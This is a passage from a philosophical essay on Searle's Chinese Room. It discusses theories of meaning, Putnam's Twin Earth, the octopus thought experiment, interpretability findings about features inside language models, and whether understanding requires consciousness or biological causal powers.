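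AI researchers can make that concession without giving up much. Herbert Simon, who had claimed in 1963 that computers have the same kind of cognition as people, made a similar one in 2002. He and his co-author Eisenstadt accepted that Searle had refuted "logical" strong AI, on which any program that passes the Turing test must understand. They defended "empirical" strong AI, on which a computer can be programmed to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. They thought that some existing programs met those criteria, partly because the programs learned to associate words with things that sensors had detected.

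Searle also makes a much bolder claim, that cameras and limbs add no understanding. The operator's ignorance can't establish this, because whether a connection with hamburgers helps give a symbol its meaning depends on what meaning is. Philosophers have developed two main kinds of theory of meaning.

### Meaning from relations inside the system

According to conceptual role semantics, a symbol gets its meaning from how it interacts with other symbols. The word "and" is the best example. Suppose someone always infers both A and B from "A # B", and always infers "A # B" from A and B together. It is hard to see what the unfamiliar symbol # could mean except "and", and connecting it to a camera would not help explain its meaning. Supporters of the theory extend the idea to words such as "hamburger", whose role includes connections with "beef", "bun", "order" and "eat". The scripts at Yale recorded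 a few such connections.

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, used a similar idea to attack Searle's premise directly. He called his theory syntactic semantics, and its central argument runs as follows:

1. Syntax concerns relations among symbols, and semantics concerns relations between symbols and what they stand for.
2. A mind can work only with what is inside it. All it has of a hamburger is an internal representation that the senses produced.
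3. So when someone connects the word "hamburger" with hamburgers, his brain connects one internal item with another.
4. Both items belong to the same system, so the relation between them is a syntactic one.

Rapaport concludes that syntax does suffice for the kind of semantics minds have. In 2006 he compared the room to Helen Keller's situation. Keller lost her sight and hearing as a small child. Her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other, and Keller realised that the spelled word stood for the water. On Rapaport's account, two streams of signals reached her brain, and she learned the word by linking them.

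A 1975 thought experiment by Putnam counts against this. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, an Englishman and his double on the other planet could have had matching internal states. Putnam held that the Englishman's word "water" still referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. If he was right, relations inside the head do not determine what a word refers to.

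Rapaport could answer that neither man would have noticed any difference, so the difference is no part of what either of them understood. That is a reasonable view of understanding, but it leaves out reference, so it doesn't fully answer Searle's complaint that the operator doesn't know what the symbols refer to. Keller's case also involves more than symbols, because real water produced one of her two streams of signals. Rapaport has shown that the brain's contribution to meaning might be entirely syntactic, but not that a brain or a computer could get meaning without input from real things like the water.

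### Meaning from links to the world

The other kind of theory starts from the link between a symbol and what it stands for. In the simplest version, a symbol refers to whatever causes it, which makes mistakes impossible. Suppose hamburgers cause a certain state in a robot, and veggie burgers cause the same state in bad light. On this version, the state means "hamburger or veggie burger", so the robot is right every time. A theory of reference needs to allow for error, and Fred Dretske, Fodor and Ruth Millikan each tried to develop one that does.

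Dretske illustrated the difficulty with bacteria that carry tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets point them towards magnetic north, which is also downwards, away from the oxygen near the surface that would kill them. If moved to the southern hemisphere, they swim up and die. The magnet might represent the direction of safe water, in which case its representation is now inaccurate, or only magnetic north, in which case it is still accurate. Millikan favours the first description, because leading bacteria to safe water explains why bacteria with such magnets survived. Dretske came to think that a state acquires its content through learning, when it takes control of an animal's behaviour because of what it indicates. Fodor held that the robot's state represents hamburgers, since veggie burgers cause it only because hamburgers do, whereas hamburgers would still cause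 it even if veggie burgers never did.

| Theory | What makes an internal state mean *hamburger* | What follows for a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role | Its relations to other internal states | The right program could be enough, even in a sealed room |
| Dretske | Learning gave it control of behaviour because it indicated hamburgers | The machine must learn, and something must connect it with hamburgers |
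| Fodor | Hamburgers cause it, and other causes depend on that connection | A robot could qualify at once, whatever its past |
| Millikan | Its history of selection gave it the job of tracking hamburgers | Design or training must count as selection |

Dretske, Fodor and Millikan can all accept Searle's premise, because on their theories two machines could run the same program while only one of them had states about hamburgers. The program alone does not fix the meaning. A computer could still understand, since computers can have histories and causal connections to the world as well as programs. But the theories have some strange results. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled an exact copy of a trained robot, Millikan would have to say that none of the copy's states meant anything yet.

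Putnam drew a related conclusion about human brains in 1981. A brain kept in a vat since birth, and fed signals by a computer, might produce sentences that sounded like English. Its word "vat" would not refer to vats, because it had never had any dealings with them, so it could not wonder whether it was in one. By the 1980s many philosophers thought that meaning depends on connections with the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Searle continued to think of meaning as subjective and connected with consciousness. He could therefore grant that the robot had every connection Dretske or Millikan required and still deny that its symbols meant anything *to* it.

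### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied these arguments to language models in 2020, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages along an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways in the other's place. It can manage small talk, but when the castaway asks how to fight off an angry bear with some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they defined as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them.

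Part of this argument was a prediction that a lack of meaning would lead to bad answers, which has not held up well. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that ChatGPT readily explains the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". The octopus could learn only from two castaways' conversations, while language models learn from an enormous range of text, including advice about bears. But Searle never relied on such a prediction, since he assumes that his operator's answers are perfect. The principle that form alone does not yield meaning could be true however good the answers are.

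The input to a language model reveals no more about its meaning than the symbols in Searle's room do. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector, a list of values adjusted during training, and then changes the vector to fit the context. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sports, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.

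In the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token. This works because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, as linguists proposed in the 1950s. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) connects that hypothesis with the vectors in current models, where related words get similar values. The approach resembles conceptual role semantics, but with statistics in place of rules of inference.

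### What researchers have found inside the models

A language model might give good answers by matching surface patterns, so researchers have looked for concepts in models' internal activity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) bases much of its case on a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues of Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. Templeton's group used a second network to separate the model's activity into millions of "features". One feature became active when the input named the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, described it in phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", or showed a picture of it. Other bridges could activate the feature weakly, but it reached its highest activity only for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had previously denied having a physical form when asked about it. When the researchers fixed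 the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered the question with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features influence one another through several steps of a computation. They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable approximation to do the tracing, then tested the results by altering features in the original model. When they prompted it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active on the way to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while others were specific to the language of the answer.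 The method has serious limits, since they reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In 2025, Tarng and colleagues found a feature for eyes. Beckmann and Queloz write that it responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face, and to code that draws eyes.

These studies are good evidence that models form structured representations. A table of memorised word sequences would have no feature for Texas that could be replaced with one for California. The interventions matter most, because they show that the features help to produce the answers and do not merely accompany them. But the studies mainly reveal conceptual roles, and Putnam's swap applies to those. Even if a feature leads the model from Dallas to Austin in the right way, that does not establish that the feature refers to Texas.

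### Whether the features refer to anything

Beckmann and Queloz raise this doubt themselves. Any system that predicts its data efficiently will have internal states that correlate with whatever produced the data, so a correlation with the bridge does not make a feature *about* the bridge. They respond by looking at how the model uses the feature. They draw on Yetman and Williams, who propose that a feature represents something only if it helps to cause the model's behaviour concerning that thing, and if the model's use of it explains why the model succeeds at its tasks. The experiment with the bridge feature supports the causal condition. Beckmann and Queloz also cite Mollo and Millière, who apply a theory like Millikan's. On their view, training is a form of selection that gives internal states functions, so a state can be mistaken, as the bridge feature was when the model described itself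 as a bridge.

Training kept the bridge feature because it improved the prediction of words. The feature's function might be to track the bridge, or only to track how people write about it. This is the same difficulty as with the bacteria, whose magnet might have the function of pointing to safe water or only to magnetic north. Later stages of training reward answers that people prefer. If people prefer true answers about the bridge, the feature survives partly because it helps the model give them, and it is more plausible that the feature refers to the bridge. But this argument depends on the history of the training, so measuring the feature alone could not confirm it.

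A language model's words might also get their reference from the people who wrote its training text. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but could still refer to elms because other people in his community knew the difference. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words might refer in a similar way, through the text's connections with its writers and the things they wrote about. If this is enough for reference, the symbols in Searle's original room also referred to hamburgers, since the people outside were writing about them. But the word "hamburger" on a printed menu refers to hamburgers too, and the menu doesn't understand anything, so this kind of reference isn't evidence of understanding.

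Other evidence concerns what text leaves out. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The models' ratings matched people's most closely on qualities that don't depend on the senses, less closely on sensory qualities, and least closely on qualities related to bodily movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual qualities. Harnad's solution would predict these results. However, the ratings are answers in words, so they don't directly show what produces them, and newer models have come out since the study.

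A 2025 study by Pi and colleagues points to the same conclusion. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Some models still attributed this belief to the person when the bag was transparent. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi's group traced many such errors to a gap in the models' knowledge of the world, since a model trained on text has never seen anything through a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared once the researchers added a sentence saying that the person could see the popcorn, so in this case text could fill the gap.

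Many current models receive more than text. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, describes systems that process images, call software tools, observe the effects of their actions and adapt. Such systems implement part of the Robot Reply, and they give the theories of Dretske and Millikan more connections to the world from which meaning could come. But as Keller and Eisenmann explain, these models convert pictures and sounds into tokens too. A man who carried out the steps by hand would receive the pictures and sounds as rows of numbers, much as he did on the ticker tape. Cameras have changed what the numbers are connected with, but Searle claimed that this connection would make no difference to understanding.

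### From meaning to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think that what researchers have found amounts to a kind of understanding. They define understanding something as grasping how its parts or aspects connect, and they distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when one feature unites many descriptions of the same thing, as with the bridge. It understands the state of the world when it links such features into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding when it replaces many memorised facts with a rule that generates them. Their evidence for the last level includes "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its examples, then suddenly starts getting new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced the memorised examples with a general rule.

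They also accept that models rely on memorised text and shallow shortcuts alongside these better mechanisms, so a good answer may come from either. Their position is therefore more careful than simply claiming that language models understand. Searle could object to their definition as he could to Choi's, since a page of rules for long multiplication would satisfy both. The studies of features are direct evidence of understanding if grasping a connection only means having a mechanism that exploits it, but not if grasping it means more than that.

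Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, rejects the whole approach. He holds that words have meaning only within human practices, in which speakers commit themselves to what they say, can be challenged on it, and bear the consequences. A language model produces sentences that people can use in such practices, but it does not take part. Neither better internal representations nor a robot body would change this, because taking part depends on one's position among others rather than on what goes on inside. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

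This view explains why experiments on features have persuaded so few sceptics, but it also implies that no experiment on a model could detect understanding. It fits some human cases poorly too. If a society refuses to accept a person's promises or testimony, that person can still understand the refusal. Fenoglio could answer that even an outcast learned the language by taking part in practices with somebody. That is true of people, but it only explains how they came to understand. It doesn't show that understanding consists in having such a position.

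Suppose Searle's operator carried out the steps of Claude 3 Sonnet by hand. The bridge feature would be a pattern in the numbers on his paper. If someone secretly raised it to ten times its maximum, his answers would begin to describe a bridge, but he would notice nothing. This is consistent with the view that meaning depends on roles, causes or functions, since none of those requires the operator to notice. Searle thinks there can be no understanding if nobody notices anything, and he needs a claim about consciousness to support that.

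## Understanding, consciousness and the man's own report

That claim about consciousness is almost absent from the 1980 paper. In a note there, Searle says that understanding implies both having intentional states and getting things right, and that only the first matters for his argument. He mentions consciousness in passing, when he allows that some chemistry other than ours might produce it. By 2010 he was saying, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that he had demonstrated that running a program is not by itself enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The encyclopedia comments that the original argument does not directly support this shift, which is fair about consciousness but less fair about intentionality, since intentionality already appears in the abstract of the 1980 paper.

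### Three things people call understanding

People use "understand" for at least three things. One is competence. Someone who understands Chinese in this sense can answer questions in it, follow directions and get the jokes. Another is having states with content, such as a belief that the man in the story left his hamburger. A third is the experience of understanding, which an English speaker has on hearing "he left the hamburger" but not on hearing the same sentence in Chinese.

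The ability to do a task, intentionality and conscious experience usually occur together, but one can occur without another. In 1978 Schank explained that by "understand" he meant that the program SAM could build a linked causal chain representing what happened in a story. SAM could do that, so by his definition it understood. Searle's desk adding machine can calculate but, he says, has no intentionality. Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, without experiencing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who is asked for the sum of 5 and 7 and says 12, although she experienced hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. That experience made no difference to her answer.

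| | The operator | The system |
|---|---|---|
| Competent use of Chinese | None, apart from following the rules | Perfect, because Searle stipulates it |
| States about the hamburger | None, as far as anyone can tell | Depends on the theory of content |
| Experience of understanding Chinese | None, by his own report | Unknown, because he reports only on himself |

Searle's original conclusion is about mental states with content. His evidence is mostly the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese, which is best suited to questions about what the man experiences.

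### What changes when the conclusion is about consciousness

Searle did not always connect understanding and consciousness so closely. When Yorick Wilks reminded him in 1982 of Wittgenstein's view that understanding can't consist in a feeling, Searle answered that he had never claimed understanding was a feeling. Ten years later he wrote that the mind consists of qualia, the subjective qualities of experience, "right down to the ground". Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, quotes both remarks and finds them hard to reconcile. They may be consistent, if only barely, since understanding might require a capacity for experience without being an experience, but Searle's emphasis had moved toward consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers concluded from the later writings that consciousness was the real issue, and Harnad argued in 2012 that even a robot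 with symbols connected to the world would lack feeling, such as the feeling of understanding.

Restating the conclusion this way makes one premise stronger. People are sometimes wrong about what they understand, but it is hard to see how the operator could have a vivid experience of understanding Chinese without noticing it. If a theory implies that whoever runs the program has that experience, the operator's report that he doesn't have it all but refutes the theory.

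But the restated argument also no longer rules out many of the views the original was meant to refute. Someone can hold that a program produces understanding without producing consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog and understand no language. To argue against such people, Searle needs the further premise that understanding requires consciousness. Hauser illustrates this with a pocket calculator. If it has no awareness, one person may conclude that it doesn't really calculate, and another that calculating doesn't require awareness. The calculator's lack of awareness is consistent with both conclusions. Hauser thinks calculators do calculate, and he counts calculating as a mental property. Dretske sided with Searle and said that people do the adding, using the machine.

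Restating the argument in terms of consciousness doesn't help with the system either. The man's report is poor evidence of what anything else in the room understands, and even weaker evidence of what it experiences.

Recent work on language models addresses understanding more than experience. Beckmann and Queloz count mechanisms inside the models as evidence of understanding, but finding a feature for Texas doesn't show whether the model experiences anything. Fenoglio's sceptical verdict, which is based on human practices, also leaves that question open. Searle could object that neither account is about understanding, but that objection again depends on the premise that understanding requires consciousness.

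### Whether the man could be wrong

When Searle first presents the example, he says it seems "quite obvious" to him that he would not understand a word of the Chinese stories, but he doesn't explain why his impression should settle the matter. Hauser objects that seeming to oneself not to understand is different from not understanding, and suggests that the man may understand Chinese unconsciously. Ordinarily a man's impression of whether he understands agrees with the evidence of his answers, because a man who knows no Chinese says so and also can't answer questions in it. Searle designed a case in which the two conflict. Functionalists and behaviourists don't think the man's impression outweighs his answers, so to give it that weight is to assume they are wrong.

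In 2002 he called the fault a Cartesian bias. Descartes could clearly imagine existing without his body and inferred that he could exist without it. The objection is that Searle, like Descartes, treats how things seem from the inside as proof of how they are.

Some evidence suggests that understanding can be unconscious. Copeland points out that parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could write those equations down. Roger Sperry's experiments on people with surgically divided brains are more relevant because they concern language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both halves of such a brain show some comprehension, but usually only the left half controls speech. The patient's brain may therefore understand more than he reports.

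Hauser quotes a 1988 paper in which Searle answers this kind of objection. Searle says the argument was never about an intuition, because the story only reminds people of a truth about syntax that they already know. But if they do know it, the man's report is unnecessary; otherwise, Searle has to defend the report. Hauser complains that the thought experiment and the formal argument each rely on the other for support.

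A better reply relies on what the man can do, not on his report. He can't say in English what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means, or pick out a hamburger when he reads the word. If someone passes in a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire, he matches the shapes, hands out a fluent message of thanks and stays in his chair. Unconscious knowledge usually affects what a person does. Researchers could discover comprehension in the half of the brain that doesn't speak only because it affected something other than speech. Kaernbach looked for such effects in people who had memorised his meaningless rules, and found no good evidence of them. Hauser calls the outward evidence that the man understands Chinese overwhelming, but that evidence consists entirely of the Chinese answers, and everything else the man does suggests that he doesn't understand.

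The premise that the man doesn't understand Chinese is secure, and it doesn't depend on people being infallible about their own minds. But this defence of it relies on the missing connections between the Chinese symbols and everything else the man knows, wants and does, and a functionalist would say that his failure to understand consists in the lack of those connections. A robot controlled by the program might have them, in which case it would leave the building if it received the note about the fire. The best evidence that the man doesn't understand Chinese is therefore no evidence that the robot wouldn't understand it.

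### Meaning that depends on nobody else

Some of the first commentators pointed out that the symbols in the room are real Chinese writing with meanings, so the man's work with them means something too, whether he knows it or not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle answered by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. The word "lobster" on a shopping list has derived intentionality, because it is about lobsters only through people's use of it. The shopper's thought about lobster has original intentionality, which Searle usually calls intrinsic, because it doesn't need anyone to interpret it. He holds that a computer's states have only the derived kind. In the 1980 paper, he says people are tempted to credit machines with more than this because tools are extensions of human purposes, so it feels natural to say that an automatic door "knows" when to open.

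As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him, Searle also holds that a state with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. The sleeper's belief about Paris still qualifies, because he could wake up and think about it. Terry Horgan endorsed this connection between intentionality and consciousness in 2013, writing that the real moral of the room is that genuine original intentionality requires states with phenomenal character, meaning that there is something it is like to be in them.

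If Horgan is right, it matters a great deal that nobody in the room notices any meaning. But experience alone can't determine what a thought is about. Hauser asks us to suppose that a person's inner symbols are experiences, which differ in how they feel instead of in shape. Explaining what they refer to would be just as hard, and Putnam's swap of Paris and London would work on them too. Putnam's Englishman and his double on the other planet could also have the same experiences when they think of what each calls "water", though on Putnam's view they are thinking about different liquids. Experience might still be necessary for reference, which is all Horgan's "requires" implies. Then something else, perhaps a causal connection, picks out the liquid, and Horgan has to explain why it couldn't do so without experience.

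Dennett denies that any intentionality is original. He thinks people attribute beliefs and desires to one another, to animals and to machines because doing so helps them predict what will happen, and that these attributions don't describe intrinsic properties. Searle's 1980 answer to his commentators also applies to this view. He argued that whenever meaning depends on an observer, it depends on the observer's own intrinsic intentionality. If a woman has beliefs only because someone else finds it useful to say so, that person needs beliefs too, and so on without end. Dennett could say that the patterns in her behaviour exist whether or not anyone uses them for prediction. That stops the regress, but it also makes her beliefs depend less on interpretation than he usually suggests.

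Dennett has a second criticism that doesn't depend on his own theory. He thinks Searle has confused the claim that syntax can't produce *meaning* with the claim that it can't produce *awareness* of meaning. Some cases support Dennett. A photograph of Turing is still of Turing even if everyone who sees it takes him for somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a robot that produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room" because it is in that room. The sentence is about that robot even if listeners think it is about another. In both cases a causal connection seems to supply the meaning, without interpretation or consciousness. The same cases count against Dennett's claim that all intentionality is derived. They give little support to strong AI, however, because a photograph of Turing understands nothing about him.

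### How to tell who understands

If understanding requires consciousness, people need some way to recognise consciousness in others. The Other Minds Reply, another objection from Yale, is that we know other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour. A computer could in principle behave just as well, so anyone who credits people with understanding must also credit the computer with it.

Searle thinks this objection deserves only a short answer. The question, he says, is what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argues that understanding can't be just computation and output, because those can exist without any mental state. He adds that it is no answer to "feign anesthesia", since anyone who studies the mind assumes that minds exist and that we can know about them, just as physicists do with physical objects.

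The distinction is sound, since a banknote can pass every test in a shop and still be a forgery. But Searle used the room to establish that computation and output can exist without understanding, so this answer depends on that argument. It also doesn't explain why behaviour is good evidence in one case and poor evidence in the other.

In his discussion of apes and dogs, Searle says people credit a dog with mental states partly because they can't otherwise make sense of its behaviour, and partly because it is made of the same sort of stuff as they are, with eyes, a nose and skin. He thinks neither reason applies to a robot known to run on a formal program.

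Both grounds have limits. Neuroscientists might one day explain everything a dog does by the firing of its neurons, and nobody would conclude that it had no beliefs. Searle would say that neurons cause beliefs and a program can't, but this relies on his syntax argument or his theory of the brain. Similarity of material doesn't help with Martians, who Searle allows might have intentionality even if their brains were made of quite different stuff. He calls this an empirical question. If conversation with them doesn't settle it, looking inside them won't either until somebody knows which features of a brain matter.

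The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of zombies, imaginary creatures that look and behave exactly like people but have no experiences. It says that, on Searle's account, we can't tell the people who really understand English from the zombies who don't. Searle thinks that brain processes cause consciousness and that the same causes have the same effects, so he can conclude that anyone with a normal working brain is not a zombie. But this reasoning doesn't cover beings with a different kind of brain, which are the cases in dispute.

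Asking a machine whether it understands doesn't help much. The same entry reports that when asked in 2024, ChatGPT said it understood English words, but it also agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and said it didn't truly understand meaning as people do. People have written both things about computers, and a model that learned from their writing can produce either, so neither answer is good evidence. The operator's denial is better evidence because people usually know whether they speak a language, and because the rest of his behavior is consistent with it.

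### Why understanding would have evolved

Searle holds that a system made of water pipes and valves, for example, could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this raises a biological puzzle, because natural selection depends on what organisms do. If one of our ancestors understood a warning about a leopard, and another merely processed it and ran just as fast, they would have been equally likely to survive, so selection could not have favoured the one who understood. The entry concludes that on Searle's account genuine understanding is epiphenomenal, or without effects. Functionalists avoid the puzzle because they hold that anything that does the whole job of understanding does understand.

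That conclusion goes too far. A steel pump could circulate an animal's blood, but it doesn't follow that hearts do nothing. Selection favoured hearts because they worked better than what competing animals had, and none of those animals had a steel pump. A follower of Searle can likewise say that brains produce intelligent behaviour through understanding, and that creatures that understood more outlived creatures that understood less and acted less intelligently. They had no competitors that could imitate understanding perfectly without having it. This answer fits well with Searle's view that mental states are features of the brain, since such features can cause behaviour.

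However, the rival could have been a brain rather than a system of pipes. Searle accepts that brains run any number of programs, so in principle a brain could have produced the same behaviour by computation alone. He needs to explain why evolution didn't produce such a brain. He could say that the neural processes behind intelligent behaviour happen to produce understanding as well, just as the substance that carries oxygen in blood happens to make it red. But the redness of blood does nothing for the animal, and he would hardly want to say that about understanding. The alternative is that understanding helps produce intelligent behaviour in living brains, and that a brain without it would either behave less intelligently or need some other mechanism that was harder to evolve. That may be true, but to support it Searle would have to say which powers of the brain produce understanding and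 what they contribute to behaviour.

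## Causal powers and the charge of biologism

Searle never said which powers of the brain produce understanding, only that brains have them and that no program supplies them by itself. Many critics took him to be restricting mental states to living tissue without a reason, a fault they call biologism.

Searle came to call his view biological naturalism. He holds that brain processes cause mental states, and that mental states are higher-level features of the brain. Similarly, the behaviour of water molecules makes a block of ice solid, although no single molecule is solid. Few of his critics object to this, since most of them also think that the brain produces the mind, but they do object to what he says about things that aren't brains.

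### Three claims about brains

It is easy to confuse three claims here:

1. Some brain processes are sufficient for a mind.
2. Anything that produces a mind must have causal powers equal to the brain's.
3. Only biological matter has such powers.

Searle asserts the first two in the abstract of his 1980 paper. He calls the first an empirical fact and means the second to be "a trivial consequence" of it. He doesn't assert the third. He leaves it to science to determine whether Martians could have minds, just as he does with whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. According to the Many Mansions Reply, another objection from Berkeley, engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes a mind requires, and these will be artificial intelligence. Searle's only objection is that this trivialises strong AI, which was the definite claim that mental processes are computations.

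Whether the second claim is trivial depends on the word "equal". Petrol engines can move cars, so anything else that moves a car must have powers equal to a petrol engine's, in the sense that it can move a car too. Electric motors pass this test although they burn nothing. In this weak sense, the second claim is trivial, but it excludes nothing, not even a computer. If "equal" also requires the engine's other powers, such as burning fuel, the claim excludes a great deal but doesn't follow from the first. Searle needs only the weak sense, because his case against programs comes from the room argument and the syntax argument. If both fail, running the right program might be one way for a machine to get the required powers.

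Other passages in the same paper go further. Searle considers computers built from plumbing, or from pebbles and a toilet roll, and says such materials are "the wrong kind of stuff" for intentionality. He also thinks intentionality is as likely as lactation to depend on the specific biochemistry that produces it. He words the remark about lactation as a guess in favour of the third claim, but he states the one about materials as fact and reports no investigation that led to it.

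### Water pipes arranged like a brain

The pipes come from his answer to the Brain Simulator Reply, which he heard at Berkeley and MIT. Its defenders imagine a program that copies every firing of the neurons in a Chinese woman's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. They argue that if she understands the story, the machine must too, because it works just as she does at the level of her synapses.

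Searle finds this an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to say, because he takes the attraction of strong AI to be that people can study the mind without studying the brain, as they can study a program without studying the hardware. But a functionalist can choose a finer level of description without giving up functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Andy Clark, who agreed with Searle in 1991 that Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants. Clark thought the organisation that matters for a mind might be as fine as that of a neural network, and he called this view microfunctionalism.

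Searle then replaces the computer with plumbing. A man operates a large set of pipes and valves in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the woman's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, he uses an English rulebook to find which taps to turn, and after the right "firings" the answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In reply to the suggestion that the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle has the man do all the firings in his imagination instead. He concludes that the program simulates the wrong things about the brain, because it copies the formal structure of the firings but leaves out their power to produce mental states.

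In the original room, Searle could at least report that he understood nothing. In the water-pipe version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the man with the taps only keeps the process going, so the verdict depends on a feeling that waterworks don't understand things. We could easily remove him by letting the water pressure in one pipe open the valve of the next. Then nobody would be left to say that he doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle could appeal only to the material or to his general argument about syntax.

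His refusal commits him to a fourth claim, that copying the pattern in which neurons make one another fire is never enough for a mind, whatever the copy is made of. It doesn't commit him to the claim that only biological matter can have a mind, since a Martian brain might have the right powers and the pipes might lack them. He can't derive the fourth claim from the syntax argument. A running program fixes a machine's causal organisation as well as its symbols, so that argument needs the premise that causal organisation is not sufficient for mental contents. For a program that copies a brain, this premise is the same as the fourth claim.

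### Milk, insulin and meat

The title of Dennett's 1980 commentary, *The milk of human intentionality*, makes fun of the comparison with lactation. Dennett says Searle treats intentionality as a wonderful substance that the brain secretes, much as the pancreas secretes insulin. He thinks the brain's product is control, because the brain takes in signals from the senses and produces appropriate behaviour. A simulated udder gives no milk, but an electronic control system can do the job of a mechanical one. If the brain's product is more like control than like milk, the brain's material matters only so far as it affects control.

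Searle can answer that he compared intentionality to lactation only because both depend on biochemistry, and that he never thought of intentionality as a fluid. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Dennett's main complaint. Biologists can say what milk is and which cells make it, but Searle can't do the same for intentionality, and he identifies the brain's special powers only as the ones that produce it.

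In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett restates Searle's view as the claim that no amount of reprogramming could give an object the power to produce a mind if it lacked that power. Dennett rejects this view, but he concedes that the right programs are unlikely, as an empirical matter, to run on anything except organic brains, because other materials may be too slow. He and Searle could therefore agree about which things have minds and still disagree about why. Dennett would say that neurons are necessary because nothing else could run the program fast enough, while Searle would say that they have a power that running the program doesn't provide at any speed.

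Steven Pinker and Margaret Boden gave reasons to doubt that the chemistry itself matters. Pinker observed in 1997 that brain tumours and nerve tissue in a dish are made of much the same stuff as a working brain but understand nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he located the brain's causal powers in the "patterns of interconnectivity that carry out the right information processing". Boden argued in 1988 that scientists explain how neurons contribute to sight or thought by describing the signals they carry. Sodium ions crossing a cell's membrane matter because they help the cell pass on a message, and something else might do that just as well. She said it is hard to see how metal and silicon could support a mind, and no easier to see how grey matter could.

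Pinker's examples show that the right material isn't enough without the right organisation, but they leave open whether that organisation would be enough in any material. Boden's argument is better because it describes how explanations in neuroscience usually work. But those explanations mostly concern abilities such as detecting an edge or recognising a word, and Searle already allows that a machine could have those abilities. Pinker also cites a science fiction story about aliens who can't believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat. The story is a good answer to anyone who dismisses water pipes at a glance, because the aliens' mistake is to trust their reaction to an unfamiliar material. Searle offers little more than such a reaction to the pipes.

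Searle countered that strong AI makes sense only if some form of dualism is true, because its supporters think the mind has no essential connection with the physical properties of the brain. On their view, he says, even an immaterial soul could run the program. But a functionalist can hold that every mind needs some physical system with the right organisation. Similarly, musicians can play the same tune on a violin or a piano, but they still need an instrument.

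### Simulated storms and artificial hearts

Searle's best-known defence is that people mistake a simulation for the real thing only when it simulates a mind. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulation of photosynthesis to produce sugar, so he asks why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. In his 1990 article he added that nobody can run a car on simulated petrol or digest a pizza by running a program.

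A simulation does produce some things, though. In the LessWrong discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, one participant grants that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet but asks whether a simulated calculator adds. It does, and a computer that emulates an old Atari console lets people play the old games. Searle would say the simulated calculator only shuffles symbols that people interpret as numbers, but he would say the same of the original, so the simulation lacks nothing that the original had.

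Unlike a computer model of a heart, an artificial heart pumps real blood, though it is made of plastic and metal. Searle has no objection to an artificial brain of this kind. The dispute is about whether a computer running a simulation of a brain, with connections to a body, would be like an artificial heart or like a computer model of a heart. Someone who thinks the brain's job is to control behaviour will compare the computer to the artificial heart. Searle thinks the brain also does something else that the computer would not do.

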